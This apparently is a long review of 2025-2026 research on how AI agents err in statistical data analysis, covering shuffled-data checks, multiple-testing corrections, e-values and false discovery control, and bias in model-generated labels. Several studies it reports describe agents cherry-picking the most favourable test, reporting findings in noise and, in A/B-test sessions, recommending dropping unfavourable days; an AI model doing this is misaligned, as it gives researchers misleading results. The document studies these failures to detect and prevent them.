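*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) introduces a procedure for yes-or-no questions. The agent answers with a number from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). It answers many times on the real data and many times on data in which the researchers have shuffled every column separately, which breaks all the relations between columns.

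In both sets of runs, the researchers also make one of five changes that should not affect a competent analyst's conclusion:

- They add irrelevant columns.
- They replace the column names with "feature1", "feature2" and so on.
- They swap the names among the columns but leave the data and the written descriptions alone.
- They tell the agent that the answer is very likely "yes".
- They tell it that the answer is very likely "no".

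Swapping names is arguably not harmless, since an agent that trusts the names may analyse the wrong columns.

The Yes check tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the real answers, with replacement, and calculates the sample's average. It does this 10,000 times, and the p-value is roughly the share of averages at or below 50.

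The Overlap check compares the answers on real data with those on shuffled data. If f_real and f_null are the two distributions after smoothing, the overlap is

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx

with the integral running from 0 to 100. An overlap of 0 means that the two sets of answers have nothing in common, and 1 means that they are identically distributed. Suppose an agent answers 70 in seven out of ten runs on the real data and 30 in the other three, but always answers 30 on shuffled data. Without smoothing, the overlap is 0.3. Rewolinski and colleagues count anything below 0.2 as a pass, but users can choose another threshold.

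| | Passes the Overlap check | Fails the Overlap check |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the Yes check | The "yes" is stable | The "yes" may not come from the data |
| Fails the Yes check | Some positive signal, but too little for a "yes" | No evidence for a "yes" |

The description in the lower left cell is incomplete, because the overlap doesn't show which way the real and shuffled results differ. If the real effect is the opposite of the one in the question, the agent may answer "no" much more firmly on the real data than on noise. That result would also fall in this cell.

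### Results on eleven datasets

Rewolinski and colleagues first tried the checks on simulated outcomes. When the outcome was pure noise, every dataset failed both checks, as it should. When the explanatory variables accounted for 1% and then 10% of the variation, the answers generally rose and the overlap fell. The answers fell for two datasets, where the effect was in the opposite direction to the one the question asked about.

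The researchers then had GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, analyse 11 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark that pairs published data with research questions. They ran the agent 100 times on the real version of each dataset and 100 times on shuffled versions, for a total of 2,200 runs across all datasets.

| Question (dataset) | Average answer, shuffled | Average answer, real | Overlap | Checks passed |
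|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get higher ratings? (teachingratings) | 7 | 70 | 0.00 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? (amtl) | 27 | 94 | 0.02 | Both |
| Do dark-skinned footballers get more red cards? (soccer) | 23 | 64 | 0.05 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? (panda_nuts) | 30 | 70 | 0.07 | Both |
| Does gender affect mortgage approval? (mortgage) | 30 | 53 | 0.10 | Both |
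| Do schools with fewer students per teacher do better? (caschools) | 17 | 56 | 0.28 | Yes check |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? (crofoot) | 25 | 30 | 0.54 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? (hurricane) | 21 | 28 | 0.55 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help dyslexic people read faster? (reading) | 25 | 21 | 0.68 | Neither |
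| Do people with children have fewer affairs? (affairs) | 30 | 21 | 0.75 | Neither |
| Does children's copying of others vary with culture and age? (boxes) | 32 | 34 | 0.84 | Neither |

For each of these questions, at least one run on the real data produced a "yes", so someone who ran the agent only once could have got a "yes" to any of them, including the six that failed a check.

Failing both checks is the right result when there is no effect, but it can also mean that the agent missed one. The original monkey study reported that location outweighed the advantage of a larger group, but the agent's average answer was only 30.

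On real data alone, the school and mortgage results look alike, with averages of 56 and 53, both significantly above 50 (p = 0.002 and 0.02). They differ in how much the answers on real data overlap with those on shuffled data. Because of the overlap for schools, Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that the "yes" about schools may have no basis in the data. This seems too harsh, because the average for schools rose from 17 on shuffled data to 56 on real data, a larger increase than for mortgages. The agent was clearly responding to something in the data, but its answers varied widely, and many were as low as those on shuffled data. Its answer probably depended on choices such as which other differences between schools it controlled for.

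The mortgage result is fragile too. If the agent's true average is 53.5, as in this experiment, a new set of 100 runs would pass the Yes check only about two-thirds of the time. The results also depend on the overlap threshold, since mortgages would have failed at 0.1 and schools would have passed at 0.3.

These p-values describe the agent's consistency on one dataset, so they do not account for sampling chance in the data. Suppose an analyst uses Kucharski's random file to ask whether women have more leisure activities than men. If Claude calculated the averages correctly, nearly every run on that file would return "yes" and nearly every run on shuffled data would return "no". The finding would pass both checks even though the numbers are random. A proper permutation test would compare the average answer for the real file with the average answer for each of many shuffled files. The analyst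 must also choose the question before seeing the data, or choose it again after each shuffle. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that even a significant result on a single dataset does not verify a scientific claim.

### How the agent found effects in noise

On shuffled data, GPT-5.2-Codex usually answered "no", but it sometimes gave a confident "yes". Rewolinski and colleagues attribute the vast majority of these errors to two causes. One is that the agent misinterpreted p-values. In a shuffled version of the data on affairs, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of parents had had an affair in the past year. The p-value for this difference was 0.78, or 0.87 in a regression with control variables. The agent reported both p-values correctly but still concluded that having children goes with fewer affairs, and answered 80.

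The other cause is that the agent tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one. For the question about children's copying, it found no effect of age and no difference between cultures in how much children copied others. But some sites differed in how often the children followed the majority (smallest p-value about 0.006), so the agent answered 70. This error is more likely when a question has several parts. In the shuffled chimpanzee data, age and help had no significant effect but sex did (p = 0.012), and the agent counted this as a weak "yes".

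Both errors occur late in the analysis, when the agent interprets its results. This fits the results of a separate experiment in which Rewolinski and colleagues compared runs of another agent system step by step. The runs agreed most on which explanatory variables to use and least on the conclusion.

### Confidence scores and human teams

Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether an agent could judge how stable a conclusion was without hundreds of reruns. A second copy of the agent reviewed the code and conclusion of each run and estimated how many of 100 slightly different but reasonable analyses would give a more positive answer. They compared this estimate with the share of other runs that actually did. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70, whatever the true share was. The correlation was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, so the estimates were less informative when the data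 contained no effect, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

Human analysts disagree as well. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave the football data to 29 research teams. Three data scientists scored the teams' reports on the agent's scale, and 76% were above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's runs. The human scores were spread fairly evenly, while the agent's clustered around 70 and 40. The human teams never analysed shuffled data, so the comparison does not show whether people report fewer false effects than the agent does.

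### Which columns to shuffle

The choice of columns determines which null hypothesis the analyst tests.

| Shuffled | Relations that remain | What the runs can test |
|---|---|---|
| Every column | None | Whether the agent finds effects in pure noise |
| Only the outcome | Those among the other columns | Whether anything in the file predicts the outcome |
| Only the explanatory variable | Those among the outcome and the other columns | Whether this variable has an effect in a randomised trial |

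Shuffling every column separately makes a dataset unrealistic. In a survey, age, income and education are related even if none of them affects the outcome, and shuffling them separately may produce 19-year-old pensioners. An agent that notices may become suspicious and answer "no" more often than it would on realistic data without an effect. The comparison would then make its answers on the real data look more unusual than they are. Agents do notice similar inconsistencies. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents smaller samples of a dataset, the agents saw that the numbers no longer matched the written description and spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile the two, so the researchers updated the descriptions to match.

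Shuffling only the outcome keeps each person's other details consistent, but it also removes any real effects of the control variables. Shuffling only the treatment preserves those effects. This suits a randomised trial, because the researchers assigned the treatment at random. Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the treatment in data from two published trials, one of a workplace wellness programme and one of financial information for mothers. They asked GPT-6-Luna for one "compelling, defensible finding", and it reported a significant effect in 67 of 68 shuffled files.

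GPT-5.2-Codex did far better on shuffled data in Rewolinski and colleagues' experiment, although it is an older model. The prompt probably explains much of the gap, because an agent can say "no" far more easily when asked a question than when asked for a compelling finding.

Outside randomised trials, none of these shuffles reproduces confounding. Suppose richer districts have both smaller classes and better test scores. An agent that forgets to control for income will report an effect of class size on the real data. All three shuffles break the link between class size and scores, so the same mistake produces no false effect on the shuffled data, which makes the effect in the real data look real.

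Repeated measurements cause a similar problem. The data on tooth loss have 1,430 rows, each for one type of tooth in one individual, so an individual can appear in several rows. An agent that treats the rows as independent overstates the evidence in the real data. Shuffling each column row by row makes the rows independent, so rerunning the analysis on the shuffled data won't reveal this mistake. To preserve the dependence, the analyst should shuffle the species labels between whole individuals, so that all of an individual's rows keep the same label.

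An analyst can also compare the real data with data that contain a small effect. Rewolinski and colleagues simulated outcomes in which the explanatory variables accounted for 1% of the variation. The football and mortgage datasets then no longer passed both checks, because the agent's average answer on the simulated data rose above 50. For a single variable, 1% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.002 in a sample of 1,000. The agent can therefore be right to answer "yes", so such data are not a negative control. They help test whether an effect exceeds a chosen size, which a school would want to know before paying for more teachers.

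In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) leave the data unshuffled and instead vary the prompt, for instance by giving agents views for or against immigration. They then check how unusual one result is among all the analyses. This can expose a result that only a biased analyst would report. But if most agents find the same chance pattern in the data, that false result will look ordinary.

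### Cost and familiar datasets

Kucharski's first analysis took a few minutes, so repeating it on 19 shuffled files would take little time. Longer analyses cost more, and Rewolinski and colleagues cite cost as the reason they relied mainly on one agent and one way of shuffling. Many questions need fewer than 100 runs. For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs gave the same classification as the full set more than 95% of the time, but the school data needed about 50 runs to reach even 50% agreement. An analyst can't tell beforehand how many runs a question will need, but answers scattered on both sides of 50 in the first few runs are a warning that it may need many.

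All the BLADE datasets come from published work, so GPT-5.2-Codex may have known the original conclusions. If it had simply repeated them, it would have given similar answers on real and shuffled data, and the Overlap check would have caught this. But memory could also sway it toward "yes" when the real data are ambiguous, and have no influence when shuffled data clearly show no effect. The answers would then differ enough to pass the check.

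Disguising a dataset only partly prevents a model from recognizing it. In Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments with the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the original study's authors in 18.7% of runs. After the researchers changed the variable names, scales and years and removed proper nouns, Claude still named the authors in 10.6% of runs.

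## False findings from repeated searching

If an analyst runs m independent tests at the threshold α and there is nothing to find, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − α)^m

At α = 0.05 this gives the 64% mentioned earlier for 20 tests, and 95% for 60. Suppose a model proposes eight unrelated themes in customers' comments and compares three age groups on each. There are three pairs of groups per theme, so the model makes 24 comparisons, for which the formula gives 71%. The true figure is nearer 65%, because comparisons on the same theme share groups. If the youngest group happens to score unusually low on a theme, for example, it will differ from both of the others.

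The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence from each test. Bonferroni's correction, which Claude applied to Kucharski's random numbers, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, m. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1 and so on. It protects equally well against false positives and misses slightly fewer real effects. Both corrections require a count of the tests, and an agent's own count is unreliable. A negative control doesn't require a count because it measures the false positive rate of the whole search, however much the tests overlap.

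Gunsilius and colleagues measured how often language model agents report false findings, using simulated data in which every true effect was zero. When asked for a compelling finding, Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time. Reaching those rates would take about 15 and 41 independent tests, respectively. The agents sometimes corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this did not restore the intended error rate because they chose which tests to count after seeing the data.

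Their alternative is to rerun the agent on random subsamples of the data and record when it picks the same analysis. The multiplier λ is the probability that the agent picks the analysis when the p-value is at most the reported one, divided by the probability that it picks the analysis at all. The corrected p-value is λ times the original. In one application, GPT-6-Luna tried to restrain its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. A multiplier of that size would turn a p-value of 0.03 into 0.073.

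An instruction can also make an agent stricter. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents simulated monthly investment returns and eight possible predictors, and asked whether they could build a forecast that beat the historical average. No predictor worked in 110 of the datasets, while in another 80 one predictor explained 1% of the variation. Liu then added a sentence telling the agents to answer "yes" only if they would reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level after accounting for everything they had tried.

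| | False positives | With the 5% rule | Real predictors detected | With the 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |
| Ordinary regression tests with Holm's correction | 8% | – | 56% | – |

The rule worked well for Opus, but it made the other two agents almost useless at finding weak effects. Regression tests with a false positive rate of 1% would still have detected about 25% of the real predictors. A researcher who had run only the negative control would have rated Sol the best of the three.

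### Eleven models and 240 experiments without an effect

The prompt in Gunsilius and colleagues' simulations practically told the model to produce a false finding. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a kind of search with less encouragement to produce one. They took real outcomes from four databases, such as sales of products on Amazon and finishing positions of Formula 1 drivers, and randomly assigned the products or drivers to a treatment that did nothing. Eleven models each analysed 240 of these experiments and told a product team whether the treatment had a significant effect.

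The models could choose which background variables to adjust for, such as how many reviews a product had received before the experiment, but not the outcome or a subgroup. Adjusting for them is a legitimate way to make an estimate more precise, because it removes differences that existed beforehand. Each model had ten rounds to write a program that calculated such variables, look at the estimated effect and its p-value, and revise the program.

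| Procedure | False positives, range across models | All models together |
|---|---|---|
| Search on the complete data, then choose an analysis to report | 9.6–12.5% | 11.1% |
| Fix each analysis before its batch of data arrives | 5.4–7.9% | 6.8% |
| Report the first analysis, without any search | – | 7.5% |

Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false positive 40% of the time. These ten analyses mostly agreed because they compared the same two groups on the same outcome, so searching among them raised the false positive rate about as much as running two or three independent tests. An agent that can also switch outcomes or subgroups can run more varied tests, which gives it more chances to find a false positive.

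The rate was above 5% even without a search, perhaps by chance. In a separate check with 2,000 new random assignments, the batch procedure's confidence intervals missed the true effect 5.0% to 5.1% of the time, almost exactly the intended 5%.

### Why the order of events protects

He and colleagues call their procedure Lock Before Reveal. It divides the experiment into ten batches, and the model must commit to a program before each batch arrives. The system analyses the batch with that program and never revises the result. The model sees the outcomes only after this analysis, and can use them to improve its program for the next batch. The final estimate averages the results from all ten batches.

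Suppose the true effect is zero and each of two analyses independently gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. An analyst who picks one in advance gets 0 on average. An analyst who looks at both and reports the higher one gets +1 unless both are −1, so the average is +0.5. Under the locking rule, the analyst may choose analysis B for the second batch because it gave +1 in the first. But luck in the first batch doesn't affect luck in the second, so the second-batch result is still 0 on average.

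In general, given everything known before a batch arrives, the expected estimate from that batch equals the true effect in it, however badly or selectively the model searches. The programs from the locked runs were no better than those from the ordinary search. When He and colleagues ran them on the complete data and reported the most significant result, the false positive rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

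Locking also makes better use of the data than a separate search sample. When the researchers set aside three of the ten batches for searching, the final confidence intervals were 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment. A version of the locked procedure that kept every useful program made them 13% to 17% narrower.

The analyst has to fix the number of batches in advance, because stopping as soon as the result is significant is another way to search. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes this problem in A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product. In some sessions, an agent recommended tricks such as removing the readings from unfavourable days. The team now audits completed sessions for exclusions made after the fact, searches across metrics or time periods, and experiments extended after someone saw the results.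 Choosing an annotation model by its results is also a search. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) studies this with peer reviews from 2020, so any share labelled "AI-written" must be false.

An analyst could also receive survey comments in batches and revise the codebook between them. But unlike a new adjustment variable, a new definition of "dissatisfied" changes what the analyst is estimating, so the average over the batches would mix several constructs. For themes, it is usually simpler to explore one part of the data and test a final codebook on the rest.

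### POPPER and e-values

Sometimes an analyst does not want to estimate one effect but to test a broad claim in several ways, and to stop once the evidence is strong enough. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system for this called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper. It works in rounds:

1. One agent proposes a test of something that should follow from the claim. It sees the names of the available tables and columns, short descriptions and the results of earlier tests, but not the data.
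2. Another model checks that the test is relevant to the claim.
3. A second agent opens the data, runs the test and reports a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. If the product is large enough, POPPER accepts the claim. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a fixed limit.

An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money a gambler holds after betting one dollar against the null hypothesis at fair odds. Multiplying e-values is like betting all of that money on the next test. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, whichever tests they choose and whenever they stop.

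POPPER accepts a claim when the product reaches 1/α. For α = 0.1, the gambler has to turn one dollar into ten. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of this is at most 10%, because a greater chance of holding ten dollars would push the average above one dollar.

The conversion from a p-value is

e = κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

The e-value averages exactly 1 if the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, the e-value is 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.05 gives 2.2 and a p-value of 0.01 gives 5. This method lets an analyst continue after a disappointing result, but it requires stronger evidence from a single test, which would need a p-value of 0.0025 to reach an e-value of 10.

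Huang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling molecule. Their numbers fit κ = 0.5.

| Round | Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the gene's protein bind to others in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Is the gene active in the same tissues as others in the pathway? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
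| 3 | Do variants that affect the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | none | – | – |
| 4 | Do rare variants of the gene go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The third test produced no p-value. Multiplying the other three e-values gives about 61, twice the published product, so the system seems to have assigned the failed test a p-value of 1, halving the product. Either way, the product is well above 10, so POPPER accepts the claim.

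The multiplication is valid only if each test adds new evidence. If an agent ran the same test three times on the same data, with a p-value of 0.05 each time, the product would be 2.24³, or 11.2, and a weak result would pass. POPPER therefore instructs the first agent to avoid redundant tests, but this safeguard depends on the agent's judgement.

### Error rates on shuffled columns

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled every column of the data separately. They used DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from published research in six fields, and two sets of claims about which genes regulate immune molecules. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now outdated, and the intended error rate was 10%.

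| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| ReAct, an agent that reasons and runs code in steps | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Self-Refine, which criticises and rewrites its code | 11.7% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
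| CodeGen, which writes the analysis code directly | 14.5% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| CodeGen with o1, an early reasoning model | 24.8% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Fisher's method, an older way of combining p-values, is unsuitable here because it assumes that the tests are independent and that nobody decides along the way whether to run another. ReAct's perfect scores on the gene claims mean little, since it detected only 1% to 2% of the true ones. POPPER detected 58% to 64% of the true claims across the three collections.

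The relevance check matters because a test can succeed for reasons unrelated to the claim. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* describes one of POPPER's errors, in which it accepted a real genetic association in one type of white blood cell as evidence that a gene regulates something it does not. Irrelevant tests can succeed even on shuffled data, because shuffling a column doesn't change its average or spread. For example, a test of whether the average differs from zero gives the same result after shuffling.

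The mathematics also can't correct for an agent's mistakes in calculating or interpreting p-values. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, POPPER's error rate on the interleukin-2 claims was 78%. Misreading p-values was the most common problem across 128 failed runs (36%), and it was also a main source of false "yes" answers in Rewolinski and colleagues' experiments.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

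POPPER limits the risk of error for each claim separately, so if someone gives it 1,000 false claims, it may accept up to 100 of them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest controlling the false discovery rate instead.

Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind do this in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), for a task that resembles finding themes in text. They had one AI model look for patterns in the behaviour of another, such as which dishes it writes longer recipes for in French than in English, or when it draws cats of one colour too often. They first tried five existing methods, in which the searching model itself decides what counts as a pattern. They then sent 100 new requests for each reported pattern and tested whether it appeared again.

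The false discovery rates of these methods ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95 when averaged over all the tasks, and from 0.08 to 1 on single tasks. The searching model often reported a general pattern based on a few striking examples.

The correction is called eBH, after the statisticians Benjamini and Hochberg, whose earlier procedure used p-values. The analyst ranks K hypotheses by their e-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th highest e-value is at least K/(kα), and counts the top k hypotheses as discoveries. Suppose there are ten hypotheses, α is 0.1 and the highest e-values are 60, 40, 35 and 12. The thresholds for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 100, 50, 33.3 and 25. The third e-value, 35, is above its threshold of 33.3, so the top three hypotheses all count as discoveries, although an e-value of 60 would not have been enough for a single discovery.

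The proof uses the fact that every accepted hypothesis has an e-value E of at least K/(kα), so its share of the list, 1/k, is at most αE/K. The false share of the list is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of the true nulls. There are at most K true nulls, and the e-value of each averages at most 1, so the false share averages at most α. The proof doesn't require the hypotheses to be independent, which is useful because themes and behaviour patterns usually overlap.

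Madras and colleagues added eBH to the five methods, using half of the requests to find patterns and the other half to test them. This lowered the average false discovery rate to about the 10% target, but also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

The paper's own method, DISCO, recovers some of that loss. With plain eBH, the analyst must fix K in advance, and an overestimate raises the e-value required for every hypothesis. If K is 40 but the agent tests only 20 hypotheses, each needs twice the e-value it would need with K set to 20. DISCO uses the number the agent actually tested. This would normally be unsafe, because the agent could stop proposing hypotheses when its results happened to look good. So in the basic version, the agent chooses hypotheses without seeing the target model's answers. It sees only which of a few broad ranges each e-value falls into. It must also stop testing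 a hypothesis after three rounds or once the e-value reaches 50.

DISCO averaged 7.1 true discoveries per run on text tasks and 6.9 on image tasks, with an estimated false discovery rate of about 1% or less. A similar method that fixes K in advance averaged 4.4 and 4.1, and the best of the original methods, given the same number of requests, averaged 4.0 and 3.7. Limiting false discoveries therefore did not have to mean making fewer true ones. The exception was a task about drawing symmetrical patterns, where DISCO found 1.1 true patterns and one of the original methods found 2.3.

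These results come from a setting where new data are easy to collect. A researcher can always send a model another 100 requests, but can't interview another 100 nurses for every theme. With a fixed set of interviews, each additional theme leaves less evidence for the others.

### How beliefs steer a search

A search also needs a way to choose which result to keep. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou asked agents whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's prompt contained a short paragraph of pro- or anti-immigration views and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent then fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

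When 42 human teams analysed the same survey data, pro- and anti-immigration teams' estimates of how much a one-point rise in the immigrant share changes support for welfare differed by 2.8 percentage points on average. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% of the human gap. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, a gap of 0.8 points remained between the agents' estimates. Shuffling had removed any relation between immigration and welfare attitudes from the data, so this remaining gap came from the agents' choices.

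According to the logs, the two sides got almost the same results in the first round. Their results diverged over the next nine, and the choice of a final model widened the gap further. When a simple regression suggested that immigration lowers support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, whereas a pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and added controls for them. Both reactions are defensible. Across this and three other questions, 137 of 160 final analyses passed a review by another language model, and at least two of three human experts approved 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the other 99, so they could not judge how selective the choice had been.

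Miao and colleagues measure selectivity with the m-value, which is twice the share of acceptable analyses whose results are at least as extreme, in the same direction, as the reported result. If the human teams had picked acceptable analyses at random, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. This comparison depends on how well the agents judged which analyses are acceptable, though about 80% of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents had also tried.

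*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a weaker effect of belief in 4,946 analyses run with four models on three datasets. Telling the agent that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference, but telling it to look for supporting evidence made a large one. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, with the prompt that most strongly encouraged searching than with the most sceptical prompt. An automated audit removed a third of all runs, which narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

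The amount of searching may explain why the two studies disagree. Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models, and belief made almost no difference in their first round either. Bertran and colleagues set no such quota, so an agent with a mild preference had fewer results to choose from. Belief can still matter without a quota. In a separate experiment by Liu, replacing a sentence that called success very unlikely with one saying that earlier research had found a real signal raised the share of positive conclusions from 32% to 61% for Opus, from 19% to 59% for Sol and from 34% to 87% for Terra.

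Two analyses can reach opposite conclusions even when their estimates are compatible. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* gave two agents the same health survey and told one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none. The first reported that 10 more units of vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006). The second reported no link (p = 0.855), but its confidence interval, from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, included the first agent's estimate. The second agent had chosen a less precise analysis and treated a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect.

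This can happen even when an agent follows its instructions. Asher and colleagues (2026) found that users can also induce coding agents to select favourable results deliberately. An analyst who suspects that a prompt is biasing the search can repeat Miao and colleagues' control by running agents with opposite views on shuffled data and comparing their estimates. Each of their runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so 20 runs per side would cost about $67.

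## Labelling errors that shuffling does not detect

A permutation test on labelled texts compares the groups' labels, not the construct those labels are meant to measure. It therefore can't detect differential labelling error, in which the model mislabels one group's texts more often than the other's.

Suppose 30% of the comments in group A and 30% of those in group B are angry. The model wrongly labels 5% of the calm comments as angry in both groups. It catches 90% of the angry comments in group A but only 70% in group B, perhaps because people in group B are more sarcastic. The reported rates are

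A: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5%

B: 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 24.5%

With 2,000 comments per group, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points. The six-point gap is 4.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.00002, and a permutation test would give much the same result. More data makes the problem worse, because the false difference stays at six points while the standard error shrinks. The false difference would usually not be significant with 200 comments per group, but it almost always would be with 20,000.

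Relabelling the texts after every shuffle helps only if the model can see the group names. If it can't, shuffling spreads the sarcastic comments about evenly over both groups, so the model misses about as many in each and the null distribution still centres on zero.

Labelling errors that occur at the same rates in both groups shrink real differences, but they do not create false ones. If the model caught 80% of the angry comments in each group and wrongly labelled 5% of the others as angry, a true difference of 10 points would appear as 7.5.

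### Accurate labels and wrong estimates

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new drug raised the log-odds of a side effect by 1.0. They then estimated this effect from the labels of three simulated annotators.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of cases among treated patients, 1% among others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
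| Misses 3% of cases among treated patients, 30% among others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator produced the estimate closest to the truth. The other two were almost equally accurate, but their estimates erred in opposite directions, so an analyst comparing only accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one over the other.

Yang and Wang also had eight models score children's essays from a randomised trial of a literacy programme. All eight sets of scores showed a significant benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human graders. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones produced a fairly low estimate. In a second reanalysis, which used economic news from Russian state television, some models' labels supported the original finding that officials were more likely to get credit for good news, while others' suggested that officials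 were more likely to be blamed for bad news.

### LLM hacking

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often model labels lead to a different statistical conclusion from human labels. The paper uses "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion, intentional or not, that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings.

The researchers collected 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, including party manifestos, tweets and open-ended survey answers. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Just under half of the groupings, such as those by the author's gender, came from the original data. The rest were based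 on whether a text contained a keyword.

For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels. A false positive is a difference that is significant only with the model's labels, and a missed effect is one significant only with the human labels. The overall error rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels.

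| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Significant, but wrong direction | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27% | 32% | 4% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

Random labels produced far fewer false positives than any of the models. Random errors are unrelated to the groups, so they mostly hide differences. The models' higher rates suggest that many of their errors depended on the group. Even when a model detected a real effect, it often got the size wrong. Only 2.7% of GPT-4o's correctly detected effects were within 10% of the size estimated from human labels.

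The false positive rates can't be compared directly with the usual 5%, because the human-labelled result is also subject to chance. If the p-value is 0.06 with human labels and 0.04 with the model's, Baumann and colleagues count a false positive, although the two results barely differ. The false positive rate approached 70% close to the threshold, but errors were also common far from it, so borderline cases don't account for all of them.

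Together, the predictors the researchers tried explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. Of that 15%, more than half came from whether there was a significant difference, 21% from the task, 10% from the distance to the significance threshold and 8% from how well the labels matched the human ones. Prompt style, such as whether the prompt included examples, explained almost nothing. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict the error rate either. In one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, which combines precision and recall, but led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

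Researchers could easily manipulate a result by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses without a difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result, and for 68% of the real differences, at least one reversed the direction. Multiple testing accounts for part of this, since there were at least 90 combinations. With only the seven best models, at least one combination still produced a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes that researchers commit to an analysis before the model they will use comes out, so that they can't try the analysis on that model first.

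### Interviews with Rohingya refugees

Baumann and colleagues show that errors often distort comparisons, but they don't show which people's texts the models misread. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) examined this in interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi neighbours about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews. ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and two versions of Llama 2 coded machine translations of the same interviews. The prompts defined each code and gave four worked examples.

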